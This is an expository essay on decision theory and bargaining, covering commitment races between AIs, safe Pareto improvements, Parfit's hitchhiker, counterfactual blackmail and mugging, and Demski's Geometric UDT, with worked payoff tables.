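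An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent gradually learns about the others while making its own choices, and it yields to any commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An agent can therefore be first by committing before it has thought much about what the other side will do. Becoming updateless has this effect because it is like making many commitments at once.

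If both sides commit without knowing about the other's commitment, the two commitments can conflict, as when two drivers in Chicken throw their steering wheels out of the window at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which the parties gain in proportion to the most each could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

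The mugging can produce the same clash. Suppose she has only $100, Omega can give away at most $10,000, and they may bargain over both the prize and the price. Her best possible deal is the full prize for $50, a gain of $4,975. Omega's best possible deal is her $100 for a prize of $100, a gain of 9,950 heads dollars. The product of their gains is largest when she pays $100 for a prize of $10,000, so the Nash solution is the deal Nesov's Omega proposed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Omega twice her gain, because its best possible gain is twice hers. She would still pay $100, but the prize would be only about $6,733. If she has committed to the Nash terms and Omega to the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms, they get nothing, though each asked only for what it considered fair.

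Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may commit unwisely, because the race rewards them for committing before they have had time to think carefully. They would all do better if everyone waited and learned more, but each does better by committing before the others. He is not certain that the problem is serious. For Nesov's agent, its seriousness depends on whether Omega has already fixed its price. If it has, she gains nothing by committing first, since her most sensible option is to find out the price and decide whether to pay.

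*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 LessWrong post, at first recommended refusing to simulate the other side before committing. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. In the demand game, refusing to simulate protects each side from being led by the other, but it doesn't make their demands match.

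### Conditional commitments

Another remedy is to make commitments that depend on what the other side has done. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers this approach. Suppose two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead commit to demanding 60% unless it learns that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each may fear that the other will see this escape clause and exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer to leave the clause out.

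The fear is reasonable. Suppose she offers $50 but will raise her offer to meet any minimum that Omega has irrevocably fixed, up to $10,000. Omega then does best by irrevocably fixing its minimum at $10,000. She could instead raise her offer to at most $100 and walk away if Omega's minimum is higher. She would still reach a deal with Nesov's Omega, and a greedier Omega would have no reason to set a minimum above $100. But the deal will fail if Omega has already fixed its minimum at $101, and any other limit she chooses will fail against a minimum just above it.

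### Safe Pareto improvements

If the two sides can't agree on a price, they may still be able to agree on a way to make failure less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed this in 2022 under the name safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off, and it is safe if it does so however the parties would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, giving each side the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war.

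Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out an example with Chicken. Before playing, the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and to let the slips determine what they really do. The payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's listed first:

| What they write | Ordinary Chicken | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
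| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The game also has an act called "concede", which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it in ordinary play, because swerving is always better for him. Under the agreement, he concedes unless both write "dare", and the first driver compensates him. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

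Each payoff v in ordinary Chicken is now ½v + 2.5. Adding a constant to all of someone's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change which gambles she prefers, so the drivers face the same strategic problem as before. If they would both have dared in the original game, they will presumably both write "dare" and be glad of the agreement, which doesn't require them to agree about who would have swerved.

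The word "presumably" depends on an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states explicitly: if two games have the same structure and neither contains an act that is always worse than another, then people will play them in corresponding ways. This is plausible for expected-utility maximisers, but rationality doesn't guarantee it, because a game like Chicken has several equilibria and players could settle on different ones in the two versions. The assumption allows comparisons that would otherwise be impossible. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone must decide which of two games her friends will play tomorrow, and she can sometimes tell that one is better for them without knowing how they would play either.

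Whether this helps in the mugging depends on what Omega and the agent can change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a safe improvement can't change an outcome if every available alternative that is better for one player is worse for the other. It must also stretch or shift each player's payoffs evenly, so two such outcomes are enough to rule out any change. With a fixed prize, every price from $50 to $10,000 is such an outcome, so the two sides can't improve the demand game in this way by themselves. They could if an outside party were willing to bet on the result, because safe improvements then exist in essentially every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

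A simpler method works if the prize can change. She and Omega agree that, whatever happens in the demand game, she will pay an extra $10 on tails and Omega will pay an extra $1,005 on heads. This adds $497.50 to her average gain and 497.50 heads dollars to Omega's at every price, and also if there is no deal, so neither side has a reason to bargain differently.

They would still have to agree on the $1,005. She would like to get $1,999 for her extra $10, and Omega would like to pay only $11. Both deals are also safe improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It resembles the original bargaining problem, but the sums at stake can be smaller. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that safe improvements are considerably larger and more common when players can pay each other than under earlier methods.

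### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to the selection problem. In their scheme, each player submits an ordinary program together with instructions for what to do if bargaining fails. The combined programs first compute what the ordinary programs would have done. If the result is wasteful, each combined program outputs a set of better outcomes it would accept, which may depend on the other program. The programs then carry out an outcome that is in both sets, or keep the original result if the sets don't overlap.

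A player might fear that her willingness to renegotiate will encourage the other side to demand more. The proposed remedy is for her to accept a fallback outcome only if it is no better for the other player than his worst efficient deal, which is roughly what he would have got by giving in completely. He then gains nothing by provoking a breakdown. If both players follow this rule, each is guaranteed at least the value of their own worst efficient deal. In the scheduling example, giving in would have been worth 1 to each person. Two programs with incompatible demands would therefore fall back on slot 3, which is worth 1 to each, instead of missing the meeting.

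In the demand game, the same guarantee gives each side no more than having no deal. If she gave in completely, she would pay $10,000 and gain nothing on average, and if Omega gave in completely, it would accept $50 and also gain nothing. The guaranteed minimum rises above zero only if giving in is better than failing to reach a deal. Suppose she has just $9,000, so that even the worst price she could agree to would leave her an average gain of $500. If her offer and Omega's minimum didn't match, they could then fall back on something like a 10% chance of a deal at $50, which is worth about $500 to her and nothing to Omega. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their guarantee can't be strengthened in general, because players with certain beliefs may get no more than this minimum.

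Their result also requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk questions this. Someone who refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against people who are willing to, and even someone who is willing might demand more once failing to agree does less harm. If Omega knew that the other player would always accept the fallback, it would have little to lose by starting at $9,000.

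## Prices and threats in Parfit's hitchhiker, Newcomb's problem and blackmail

Prices are hard to judge in counterfactual mugging because Nesov doesn't say why Omega wants the $100. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver has ordinary motives, and a deal leaves both the driver and the hitchhiker better off. In blackmail, only the blackmailer wants the conversation to happen.

### The hitchhiker and the driver

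*Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives Yudkowsky's version. A woman is dying of thirst in the desert when a car stops. She and the driver are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is extremely good at reading faces. He offers to take her to town if she will then give him $100 from a cash machine. She says yes, but she knows that once in town she will have no reason to pay. The driver sees that she is lying and leaves without her. Another account, also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, sets the price at $1,000 and has the driver say he doesn't want to bother with small claims court, so an ordinary contract won't save her.

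Once in town, an updateful agent would refuse to pay because she would already be safe, so the driver never takes her there. An updateless agent would pay, so the driver takes her and she lives. Paying is easier to defend here than in the mugging because, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, she already has what she wanted when she gives something up. Under version (B) of Gauthier's view, someone in a one-off mugging may refuse, but the hitchhiker should pay, since she knows that being a payer saved her life.

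Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and costs the driver $20 in petrol and time, and he charges $100. If he predicts correctly with probability r whether she will pay, she does better as a payer when r × 999,900 is more than (1 − r) × 1,000,000. This is true for any r above 50.003%, so his predictions only have to be slightly better than chance. Even if he is unsure, he gains on average from driving anyone he thinks is more than 20% likely to pay. At a price of $21, he would have to be more than 95% sure, so a lower price makes it harder to get a lift from a driver who has doubts.

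### What a willing payer can expect to pay

At a price of p dollars, she gains 1,000,000 − p and the driver gains p − 20. Any price between $20 and $1,000,000 leaves both better off, and their gains add up to $999,980. The Nash bargaining solution divides this equally, at a price of $500,010. Like Nesov's Omega, a driver who asks for $100 is asking for far less than a standard theory of bargaining would give him. His position is strong because no other driver is there. If a second driver would take her for $50, she has no reason to pay the first one more than that, and the Nash price falls to $35.

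Now suppose the driver can charge whatever he likes and can see in her face the most she would pay. Her gains then depend on her ceiling, as follows:

| Her policy | Driver who sets his price after reading her | Driver whose price is always $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay anything below $1,000,000 | $1 | $999,900 |
| Pay at most $100 | $999,900 | $999,900 |
| Pay at most $21 | $999,979 | $0 (she dies) |

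Someone who would pay anything pays the first driver $999,999, nearly the whole value of her life. A ceiling of $21 is the best of the three policies with him, but the second driver would leave her to die. If she doesn't know which driver she will meet, lowering her ceiling from $100 to $21 risks $999,900 to save $79. This is worthwhile only if fewer than about one driver in 12,700 has a fixed price. If the fixed price is $1,000 instead, she should raise her ceiling from $100 to $1,000 if more than about one driver in 1,100 has that fixed price.

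Ideally, the hitchhiker would have a low price ceiling for drivers who adapt to her and a high one for drivers who don't. But then every driver would have a reason to stop adapting, and she and the driver would again be competing over who commits and who adapts.

Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, describes a seller in an even stronger position, who owns a bauble that can save a civilisation and has committed to rejecting any price below 99.9% of its value. Yudkowsky replies in the comments that the buyer can commit to paying at most 10%, and that a seller who follows causal decision theory will then accept 10%. He doesn't conclude that buyers should always do this, but he thinks that if there is an obvious fair division, such as half each, it is probably rational to turn down anything noticeably worse. For the hitchhiker, this means refusing to pay more than about $500,000.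 That would protect her from a driver who charges the most she is willing to pay, but she would die if she met one who had committed to charging $600,000.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a less drastic rule. Two players are dividing $10, and one demands $9 and will not change the demand. If the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, the inflexible player averages slightly less than $5, so nobody gains by imitating that player. Under the same rule, if a driver asks for $600,000, the hitchhiker should agree with a probability just under 83%, because he would gain $599,980 instead of the fair $499,990. She would have to randomize in the desert, perhaps by drawing lots in front of him, and be bound by the result. She would then have an 83% chance of surviving an inflexible driver, and a flexible one would gain nothing by asking for more than the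 fair price. It is still a lot to ask of someone dying of thirst to accept a 17% chance of death over a difference of about $100,000.

### Offering Newcomb's predictor a share

A player might also try to bargain in Newcomb's problem by promising the predictor part of the million. As the problem stands, this achieves nothing, because the predictor's rule doesn't depend on promises. A one-boxer who promises $300,000 finds the box full, as she would have without the promise, and is $300,000 poorer if she keeps her word. A two-boxer who makes the same promise still finds the box empty and gets only $1,000.

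*Parfit's Hitchhiker* remarks that the driver at least acts for understandable reasons. In Newcomb's problem, a bribe can work only if the predictor wants money and its rule responds to offers it foresees. Even then, the bribe fails if the million is the predictor's own, because the predictor would gain only by getting back more than $1,000,000, and no agent would gain by agreeing to that.

Suppose that a sponsor provides the million, and the predictor puts it in the box only for people who will give the predictor at least m dollars afterwards. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver whose trip costs nothing. An updateful agent would have no reason to share the million once she had it, so the predictor leaves her box empty. An updateless agent can agree to any price up to $1,000,000, and the Nash price is $500,000. She was better off when the predictor had no interest in money, because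 she could get the whole million by taking one box.

A one-boxer might want to bargain over the other $1,000. She could plan to take both boxes and give the predictor $500, hoping it counts this as one-boxing. If it does, she ends up with $1,000,500, and if it doesn't, she has at most $1,000. The plan is worth trying only if she is more than 99.95% sure that the predictor would count it as one-boxing, whereas 99.5% is enough for the person in the mugging who offers $50.

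### Counterfactual blackmail

Like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a blackmailer looks for people who will pay, but nobody wants to be a blackmailer's target. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a case, counterfactual blackmail, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An AI has become rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost them both at least $150 million. Once he deploys the virus, it will stop only if the AI pays $100 million within a day. He is very risk-averse, so he will deploy it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

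| | AI | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| He deploys the virus and the AI pays | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| He deploys the virus and the AI refuses | −$150 million | −$150 million |
| He doesn't deploy the virus | $0 | $0 |

A causal decision theorist pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. If he foresees that the AI's policy is to refuse, he doesn't deploy it, so a policy of refusing costs the AI nothing.

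This doesn't require perfect prediction. Even if the researcher weren't averse to risk, he would gain on average only if he thought the AI was more than 60% likely to pay. The AI does better by refusing as long as refusers face the virus less than two thirds as often as payers do.

According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the standard view is that blackmail is one of the situations in which it would be better to be irrational. On this view, people who refuse do well because of their disposition, but refusing would still be a mistake once the virus had been released. Parfit thought the same about ignoring a bomb threat made to get a coconut. An updateless agent answers that her policy can deter the blackmailer only if it also covers what she would do if he threatened her.

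A causal decision theorist might try to get the same protection by adopting a policy of refusal in advance. Pruss (2015) points out that the agent could later drop this policy, and would be better off doing so once the blackmail had begun. He has experimented with a model in which making a commitment changes what the agent values. For this to work here, the AI would have to mind breaking its commitment more than losing the extra $50 million that refusing costs compared with paying.

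*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds a version called retro blackmail, in which the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. He has a copy of the AI's original code and uses it to predict whether the AI will make itself refuse to pay. A causal decision theorist turns down the chance to change because it reasons that its choice has no effect on what he finds in the copy. If it expects him to deploy the virus regardless, committing to refuse would increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the change. An agent that regards its own choice and the copy's as the output of one computation would make the change, and he would not deploy the virus.

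Evidential decision theorists can lose money to a demand that contains no threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost an AI $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks the AI for $100 million if there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. He explains this rule in his message but doesn't say which case holds. An AI that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. It loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, so it loses an average of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

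### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent who rejects every demand is safe from the researcher but dies in the desert, so she needs some way to tell the two situations apart. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Richard Kennaway suggests comparing each with how things stood before the negotiation. A shopkeeper adds an option and leaves the others as they were, whereas a blackmailer takes away the option of carrying on as before. Armstrong replies that people often disagree about how things stood. A tax sounds like a service if the police protect those who pay it, and like a threat if they smash up the shops of those who don't. To decide which description fits a particular tax, people first have to agree on what the shop owners were entitled to expect.

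Another possible baseline is what the other party would do if it couldn't predict you. A demand then counts as a threat if it leaves you worse off than that baseline whether you accept or refuse. This seems to work for counterfactual blackmail. A researcher who couldn't predict the AI wouldn't dare to deploy the virus, so the AI would lose nothing, and his demand makes it worse off. It also works for the message about the scandal, since a researcher who couldn't predict the AI would have no reason to write to it.

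Parfit's hitchhiker is less straightforward, because whether the driver is making an offer or a threat depends on what he would do if he couldn't read faces. If he thought that fewer than one stranger in five would pay, he would drive past. A rescue for $100 is far better than that, so it counts as an offer. If he thought that half would pay, he would take everyone, and the hitchhiker could ride for free. Compared with that, demanding $100 looks like a threat to leave the hitchhiker in the desert. But a hitchhiker who refuses to pay on these grounds will die there, because the driver can see that he doesn't mean to pay.

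The baseline fails in the opposite direction if the blackmailer is less cautious. Suppose the researcher is risk-neutral and believes that 70% of trading programs would pay. If he couldn't tell which ones would pay, he would deploy the virus against all of them. Facing the virus is then the baseline, so his demand doesn't count as a threat. But he can tell which ones would pay, so a policy of refusing would deter him.

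In the mugging, the baseline is unclear because Nesov doesn't say what Omega would do if it couldn't predict people. If Omega wouldn't play at all, the agent would get nothing in either branch. Compared with this, being someone who pays earns her $4,950 more on average, which makes the mugging an offer, but on tails paying leaves her $100 worse off. So she can't use the baseline to decide whether to pay unless she has already decided whether heads still counts once she has seen tails.

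Under a simpler test, the demand is a threat when she would fare better if the other side knew she would refuse than if it knew she would accept.

| Case | Known to accept | Known to refuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, price fixed at $100 | +$999,900 | $0 | Offer |
| Mugging, averaged over the toss | +$4,950 | $0 | Offer |
| Counterfactual blackmail | −$100 million | $0 | Threat |
| Message about the scandal | −$100.2 million | −$0.6 million | Threat |
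| Driver asks for $999,999 but would take $21 | +$1 | +$999,979 | Threat |

In the last row, the refuser would pay at most $21. A driver offering to save her life hardly seems a blackmailer, yet she would do better if he knew she would refuse his price. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Oscar Cunningham proposes a similar definition: a commitment is blackmail if it makes you wish you had committed to refusing. Armstrong replies that all his examples fit this definition, including the ones meant to be ordinary sales. From Omega's side, someone who insists on paying $50 instead of $100 would also be making a threat.

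Cunningham then argues that blackmail is a dispute about dividing gains. Suppose a blackmailer holds letters whose publication would cost him M pounds and his victim N pounds. Compared with publication, destroying them saves the two of them M + N. The natural division is for each to keep their own saving, so the blackmailer destroys the letters and charges nothing. If he asks for money, he demands more than his share, as the driver does when he asks for $999,999. One rule, to reject anything less than a fair share, would then cover both cases. This explains why no sharp line separates threats from high prices, but the rule depends entirely on what counts as fair. Most people would agree that the blackmailer should get nothing for the letters, but some would say that $20 is a fair price for the ride out of the desert and others $500,010.

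An updateless agent compares the columns of the table and picks the policy with the higher value, without having to distinguish threats from offers. But she has to know how the other side would treat someone who refused, and blackmailers have a reason to change that treatment.

### Blackmailers who ignore refusals

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he gives her $1,000. If Bob refuses, pressing the button only makes Alice poorer, so Bob can safely refuse unless she has committed to pressing it. (The researcher has no such problem, because his virus goes off without any further decision from him.)

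*The Blackmail Equation* points out that if the blackmailer can credibly commit, it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt him, because a perfectly rational victim pays and he never has to do it. This assumes that the victim takes his commitment as given. If she might refuse, his costs matter, because a threat that demands D dollars and costs K dollars to carry out is profitable only if the victim pays with a probability above K/(D + K). That threshold is one third for Alice and 60% for the researcher.

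A blackmailer could also commit to making his threat even against people he expects to refuse. If the researcher deploys the virus against everyone, the AI loses $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so the policy of refusing no longer protects it. According to a comment under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, the two sides seem to face the same choice of whether to let their strategy depend on the other's. The target's reason for ignoring threats is also the threatener's reason for ignoring refusals. If both follow that reasoning, they each lose $150 million.

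How the AI should respond depends on how common such blackmailers are. Suppose a fraction h of researchers would deploy the virus regardless, and the rest only against programs that would pay. A program that always pays loses $100 million, and one that always refuses loses $150h million on average, so refusing is better if h is below two thirds. Paying only the researchers who have committed costs even less, $100h million on average, if h stays the same, but it gives the others a reason to commit. If h rises by more than half as a result, for example from 10% to 20%, the AI would have done better to refuse everyone.

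The rule for dealing with the $9 rock also allows a compromise here. The AI could pay with a probability just under 60%, so that no researcher gains on average from deploying the virus, whether or not he has committed. It would then lose an average of $120 million, instead of $150 million, to a researcher who attacks regardless. This removes the incentive only for blackmailers who know the AI's policy and care about their own losses. A researcher who wrongly expected the AI to give in would still deploy the virus, and at least 40% of the time he and the AI would each lose $150 million.

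## Bargains between the heads self and the tails self

Another possible pair of bargainers in the mugging is the person the agent is if the coin lands heads and the person she is if it lands tails. Only one of these selves ever exists, so they can't speak to each other, but each can gain or lose by what the other would do. If each cares only about her own money, which policy would they agree on?

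In Nesov's version, the heads self and the tails self wouldn't agree to pay. The tails self gives up $100, and the heads self gets $10,000 that she can't share. The heads self can't offer a favour in return, since Omega asks nothing of her. Abram Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, concludes that the self who pays only loses and has no motive to bargain. An updateless agent pays anyway, because she doesn't need the tails self's consent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, compare her to a utilitarian whose population is her own possible selves, and who will take a little from one to give a lot to another.

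### The symmetric mugging

The two selves do have something to trade if Omega asks both of them for money. In this version, Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* credits this version to Chris Leong and a user called cousin_it, who thought of it independently.

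| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 |

This is usually called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Each self saves $100 by refusing, whatever the other would do, but both are better off if both pay. If they could bargain, they would agree to pay.

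In the original mugging, someone who refuses to pay could argue that the coin landed tails, so what happens on heads no longer matters. In the symmetric version, whichever way the coin lands, someone who reasons like this gets nothing and someone who pays gets $9,900. cousin_it could not think of a case in which ignoring the other branch leaves a person richer for certain.

The refuser can reasonably reply that she can pay in the symmetric version without caring about the other branch. If she expects to make the same decision on heads as on tails, then by paying she learns that Omega is about to give her $10,000 in her own branch. An evidential or functional decision theorist would pay for this reason. In Nesov's version, paying on tails brings no such reward, so she can consistently pay in the symmetric version and refuse in Nesov's.

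The link between the two decisions is weaker if Omega asks for $200 on tails and still only $100 on heads. Someone might then pay $100 but refuse to pay $200, so she can't infer as easily from one decision what the other would be. Two selves who bargained would still agree to pay, and would gain $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But the tails self still gets something for her money, unlike in the original problem. The symmetric mugging is a good argument against ignoring what one would have done in the other branch, but a much weaker argument for making a sacrifice that is repaid only in the other branch.

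Leong later changed the numbers in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, where Omega writes down what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, seals this in an envelope and asks her for $1. If Omega wrote that she would have refused, it does her $1 million worth of damage. One commenter says he would refuse because his other self doesn't exist and so can't be punished or get him punished. Someone replies that he has just told everyone what he would do if the coin had landed the other way, so Omega will have written that he refuses and will punish him.

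Another commenter objects that the new version is extortion, whereas the old one was more like a bribe, and that it may be wise to accept bribes and resist extortion. Leong responds by stipulating that nobody will ever know and that the agent can't discourage Omega. Then someone known to refuse loses $1 million and someone known to pay loses $1, so the policy of paying is clearly better. The $10,000 version avoids the question of extortion, since Omega takes nothing from people who refuse.

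### Betting on the coin

cousin_it has another argument, which applies to Nesov's version. Suppose the agent can bet on Omega's coin before the toss, at even odds. Someone who would refuse to pay Omega bets X dollars on heads, so she ends up with X on heads and −X on tails. Someone who would pay Omega bets X − 5,050 dollars on heads instead (if this is negative, she bets 5,050 − X on tails). She ends up with

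- on heads, 10,000 + (X − 5,050) = X + 4,950
- on tails, −100 − (X − 5,050) = −X + 4,950.

Whatever the refuser bets on the coin, the payer can choose a bet that leaves the payer $4,950 ahead of the refuser whether the coin lands heads or tails. The refuser can't get ahead on both outcomes, because the payer will be ahead on at least one of them whatever the two of them bet.

If the refuser doesn't bet, the payer puts $5,050 on tails. The bet moves money from the heads branch to the tails branch, which the heads self could not do alone. With a bet of b dollars on tails, the heads self gains 10,000 − b and the tails self gains b − 100, so both gain if b is between $100 and $10,000. The Nash bargaining solution makes these gains equal, which gives b = $5,050, the bet cousin_it chose. The counteroffer of $50 for $5,000 in the comments under Nesov's post gives the same result, but there Omega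 itself would have spread the prize over both branches.

The obvious objection is that Nesov's story rules out such a bet because the agent learns of the game too late. If she had known enough to bet $5,050 on tails, she would also have known enough to commit to paying, and almost everyone agrees that she should have. *Counterfactual Mugging* describes the dispute as only about people who made no such commitment.

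The bet also gives the tails self no reason to pay. Once the coin has landed tails, she has won $5,050 and would still be $100 richer if she refused Omega. If she does refuse, her heads self loses the bet and gets no prize. The bet makes the deal fair to both selves, but they still need a way to hold the tails self to it. The argument does establish that paying, combined with the right bets, is better than refusing with any bets. Someone with no access to a bookmaker can accept this and still refuse to pay.

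### Geometric UDT

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) turns this kind of bargaining into an updateless decision theory (UDT) in which the bargainers are hypotheses about the world. The procedure has three steps.

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Work out π₀, the policy that an updateful agent would follow. This is the disagreement point.
3. Choose the policy π that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains, (E[u | H₁, π] − E[u | H₁, π₀]) × (E[u | H₂, π] − E[u | H₂, π₀]) × …

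E[u | H₁, π] is the expected utility of following policy π if H₁ is true. The aim is to choose a policy that leaves no hypothesis worse off than it would be under an updateful agent, and that includes any trades that benefit every hypothesis.

In Demski's example, a superintelligent AI must find out whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely, and the AI will know the answer within three seconds of being switched on. If humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing.

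In the first version, each hypothesis cares only about the world in which it is true. In the second, the hypotheses are "nosy neighbours". If humans value puppies, they also want there to have been puppies in the world where humans value rainbows, and just as much as in their own. The average values are:

| Policy | Own world only | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
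| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless AI does what humans want in the first version. In the second, it fills the universe with rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies.

Geometric UDT avoids this. An updateful AI makes what humans value, which yields 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would raise the first value to 200 and lower the second to zero, so the product of the gains would be 100 × (−90) = −9,000. Every policy that raises one value lowers the other, so the product can't exceed zero, and humans who love puppies get puppies. The AI gives up 5 units of average value to guarantee this.

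A trade would be possible if, say, each world were twice as good at producing what is valued in the other. Making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world would then give the hypotheses 200 and 180 instead of 100 and 90, so Geometric UDT would make the swap.

One commenter thinks that always making rainbows is right in the second version. If both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replies that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. That isn't quite right, since people who turned out to love rainbows would get 200 from the all-rainbow policy and only 100 from Geometric UDT. Demski's stronger point is that the all-rainbow policy would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turned out to love puppies. Deciding whether to give up 5 units to insure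 against that is much like deciding whether the tails self may veto a payment that is good on average.

The proposal also has a technical problem when two hypotheses assign opposite values to the same thing. Suppose utility rises with the number of kittens under one hypothesis and falls under another. Any change in the number of kittens lowers utility under one of them, so under any policy that lowers neither, both gains are zero. The product of all the gains is then zero, however much the other hypotheses would gain from a trade, and Geometric UDT is indifferent between making the trade and not making it. Demski acknowledges this and suggests that the policy may only need to suit a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

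A commenter points out that the product is also positive when both hypotheses lose. If one hypothesis loses 10 and another loses 20, the policy scores 200, which beats the 30 scored by a policy under which they gain 5 and 6. This is easy to rule out by considering only policies under which no hypothesis loses, as the rest of this section does.

### The mugging as a bargain between hypotheses

With Nesov's payoffs, whether the agent pays depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Suppose first that "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, each caring only about money in its own branch. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so the disagreement point is zero for both. If the agent pays with probability r, heads gains 10,000r dollars and tails loses 100r, so the product of the gains is −1,000,000r². This is highest when r is zero, so the agent refuses.

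Now suppose the only hypothesis is that Omega has tossed a fair coin and follows its stated rule. The uncertainty about the coin is then within the hypothesis. Paying with probability r gains 4,950r dollars on average, so the agent pays with probability 1.

In the symmetric mugging, she pays under either division. With separate hypotheses, paying for certain on both sides gives a product of 9,900 × 9,900, or about 98 million. Paying with a lower probability can also benefit both sides, but it gives a smaller product.

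*Geometric UDT* mentions the option of giving each hypothesis a weight that depends on its probability, to make the result less sensitive to how one divides the prior. This doesn't help in the mugging, because the tails hypothesis loses money by any payment and would have a veto even if its weight were tiny. An agent who respects the veto acts as if the probability of tails were at least 100/101, or about 99%, although the coin is fair. At any lower probability, paying would be worthwhile on average.

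The disagreement point matters too. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an Omega that comes back every week and asks for another $100 on the strength of the same toss. An ordinary updateless agent pays every time, but Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish. To show how bargaining might justify paying only sometimes, he supposes that the agent has $500, that Omega will come five times and that each self ends up with nothing if they fail to agree. The selves then maximise the product of their final wealth:

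| Payments | Heads self ends with | Tails self ends with | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

They agree on two payments. But if the agent kept her $500 when they failed to agree, as she would under Geometric UDT, the tails self would veto even the first payment. It is hard to see why a tails self who refused to bargain should lose money she already has. An ordinary updateless agent who valued every doubling of her wealth equally would also choose two payments, because maximizing the product of two equally likely amounts also maximizes their average logarithm. So the example may illustrate risk aversion rather than bargaining.

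Treutlein (2023) encounters the same difficulty in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which considers agents in distant parts of the universe. These agents can't communicate, but they might help each other's causes because they reason alike. He argues that the Nash solution could be a natural point of agreement, but finds it unclear what the disagreement point should be when no bargaining actually happens. In his model, an agent weights the help she gets from another type of agent by how likely she thinks it is that such agents exist. A tails self who knows that the coin landed tails gives her heads self a probability of zero, so she wouldn't gain selfishly even if her heads self had something to offer.

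### What belongs inside one hypothesis

Demski separates hypotheses because we may be unsure which prior is right. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an AI that is meant to act on humanity's prior, but humans have only narrowed this down to two candidates, and acting on one would lead to disaster if the other were correct. The AI should find out which is correct and act on it, instead of acting on a 50–50 mixture forever. If hypotheses are candidate priors, every one that treats Omega's statements as true gives the coin in the mugging even odds. Uncertainty about the coin therefore belongs within each hypothesis, and the agent pays.

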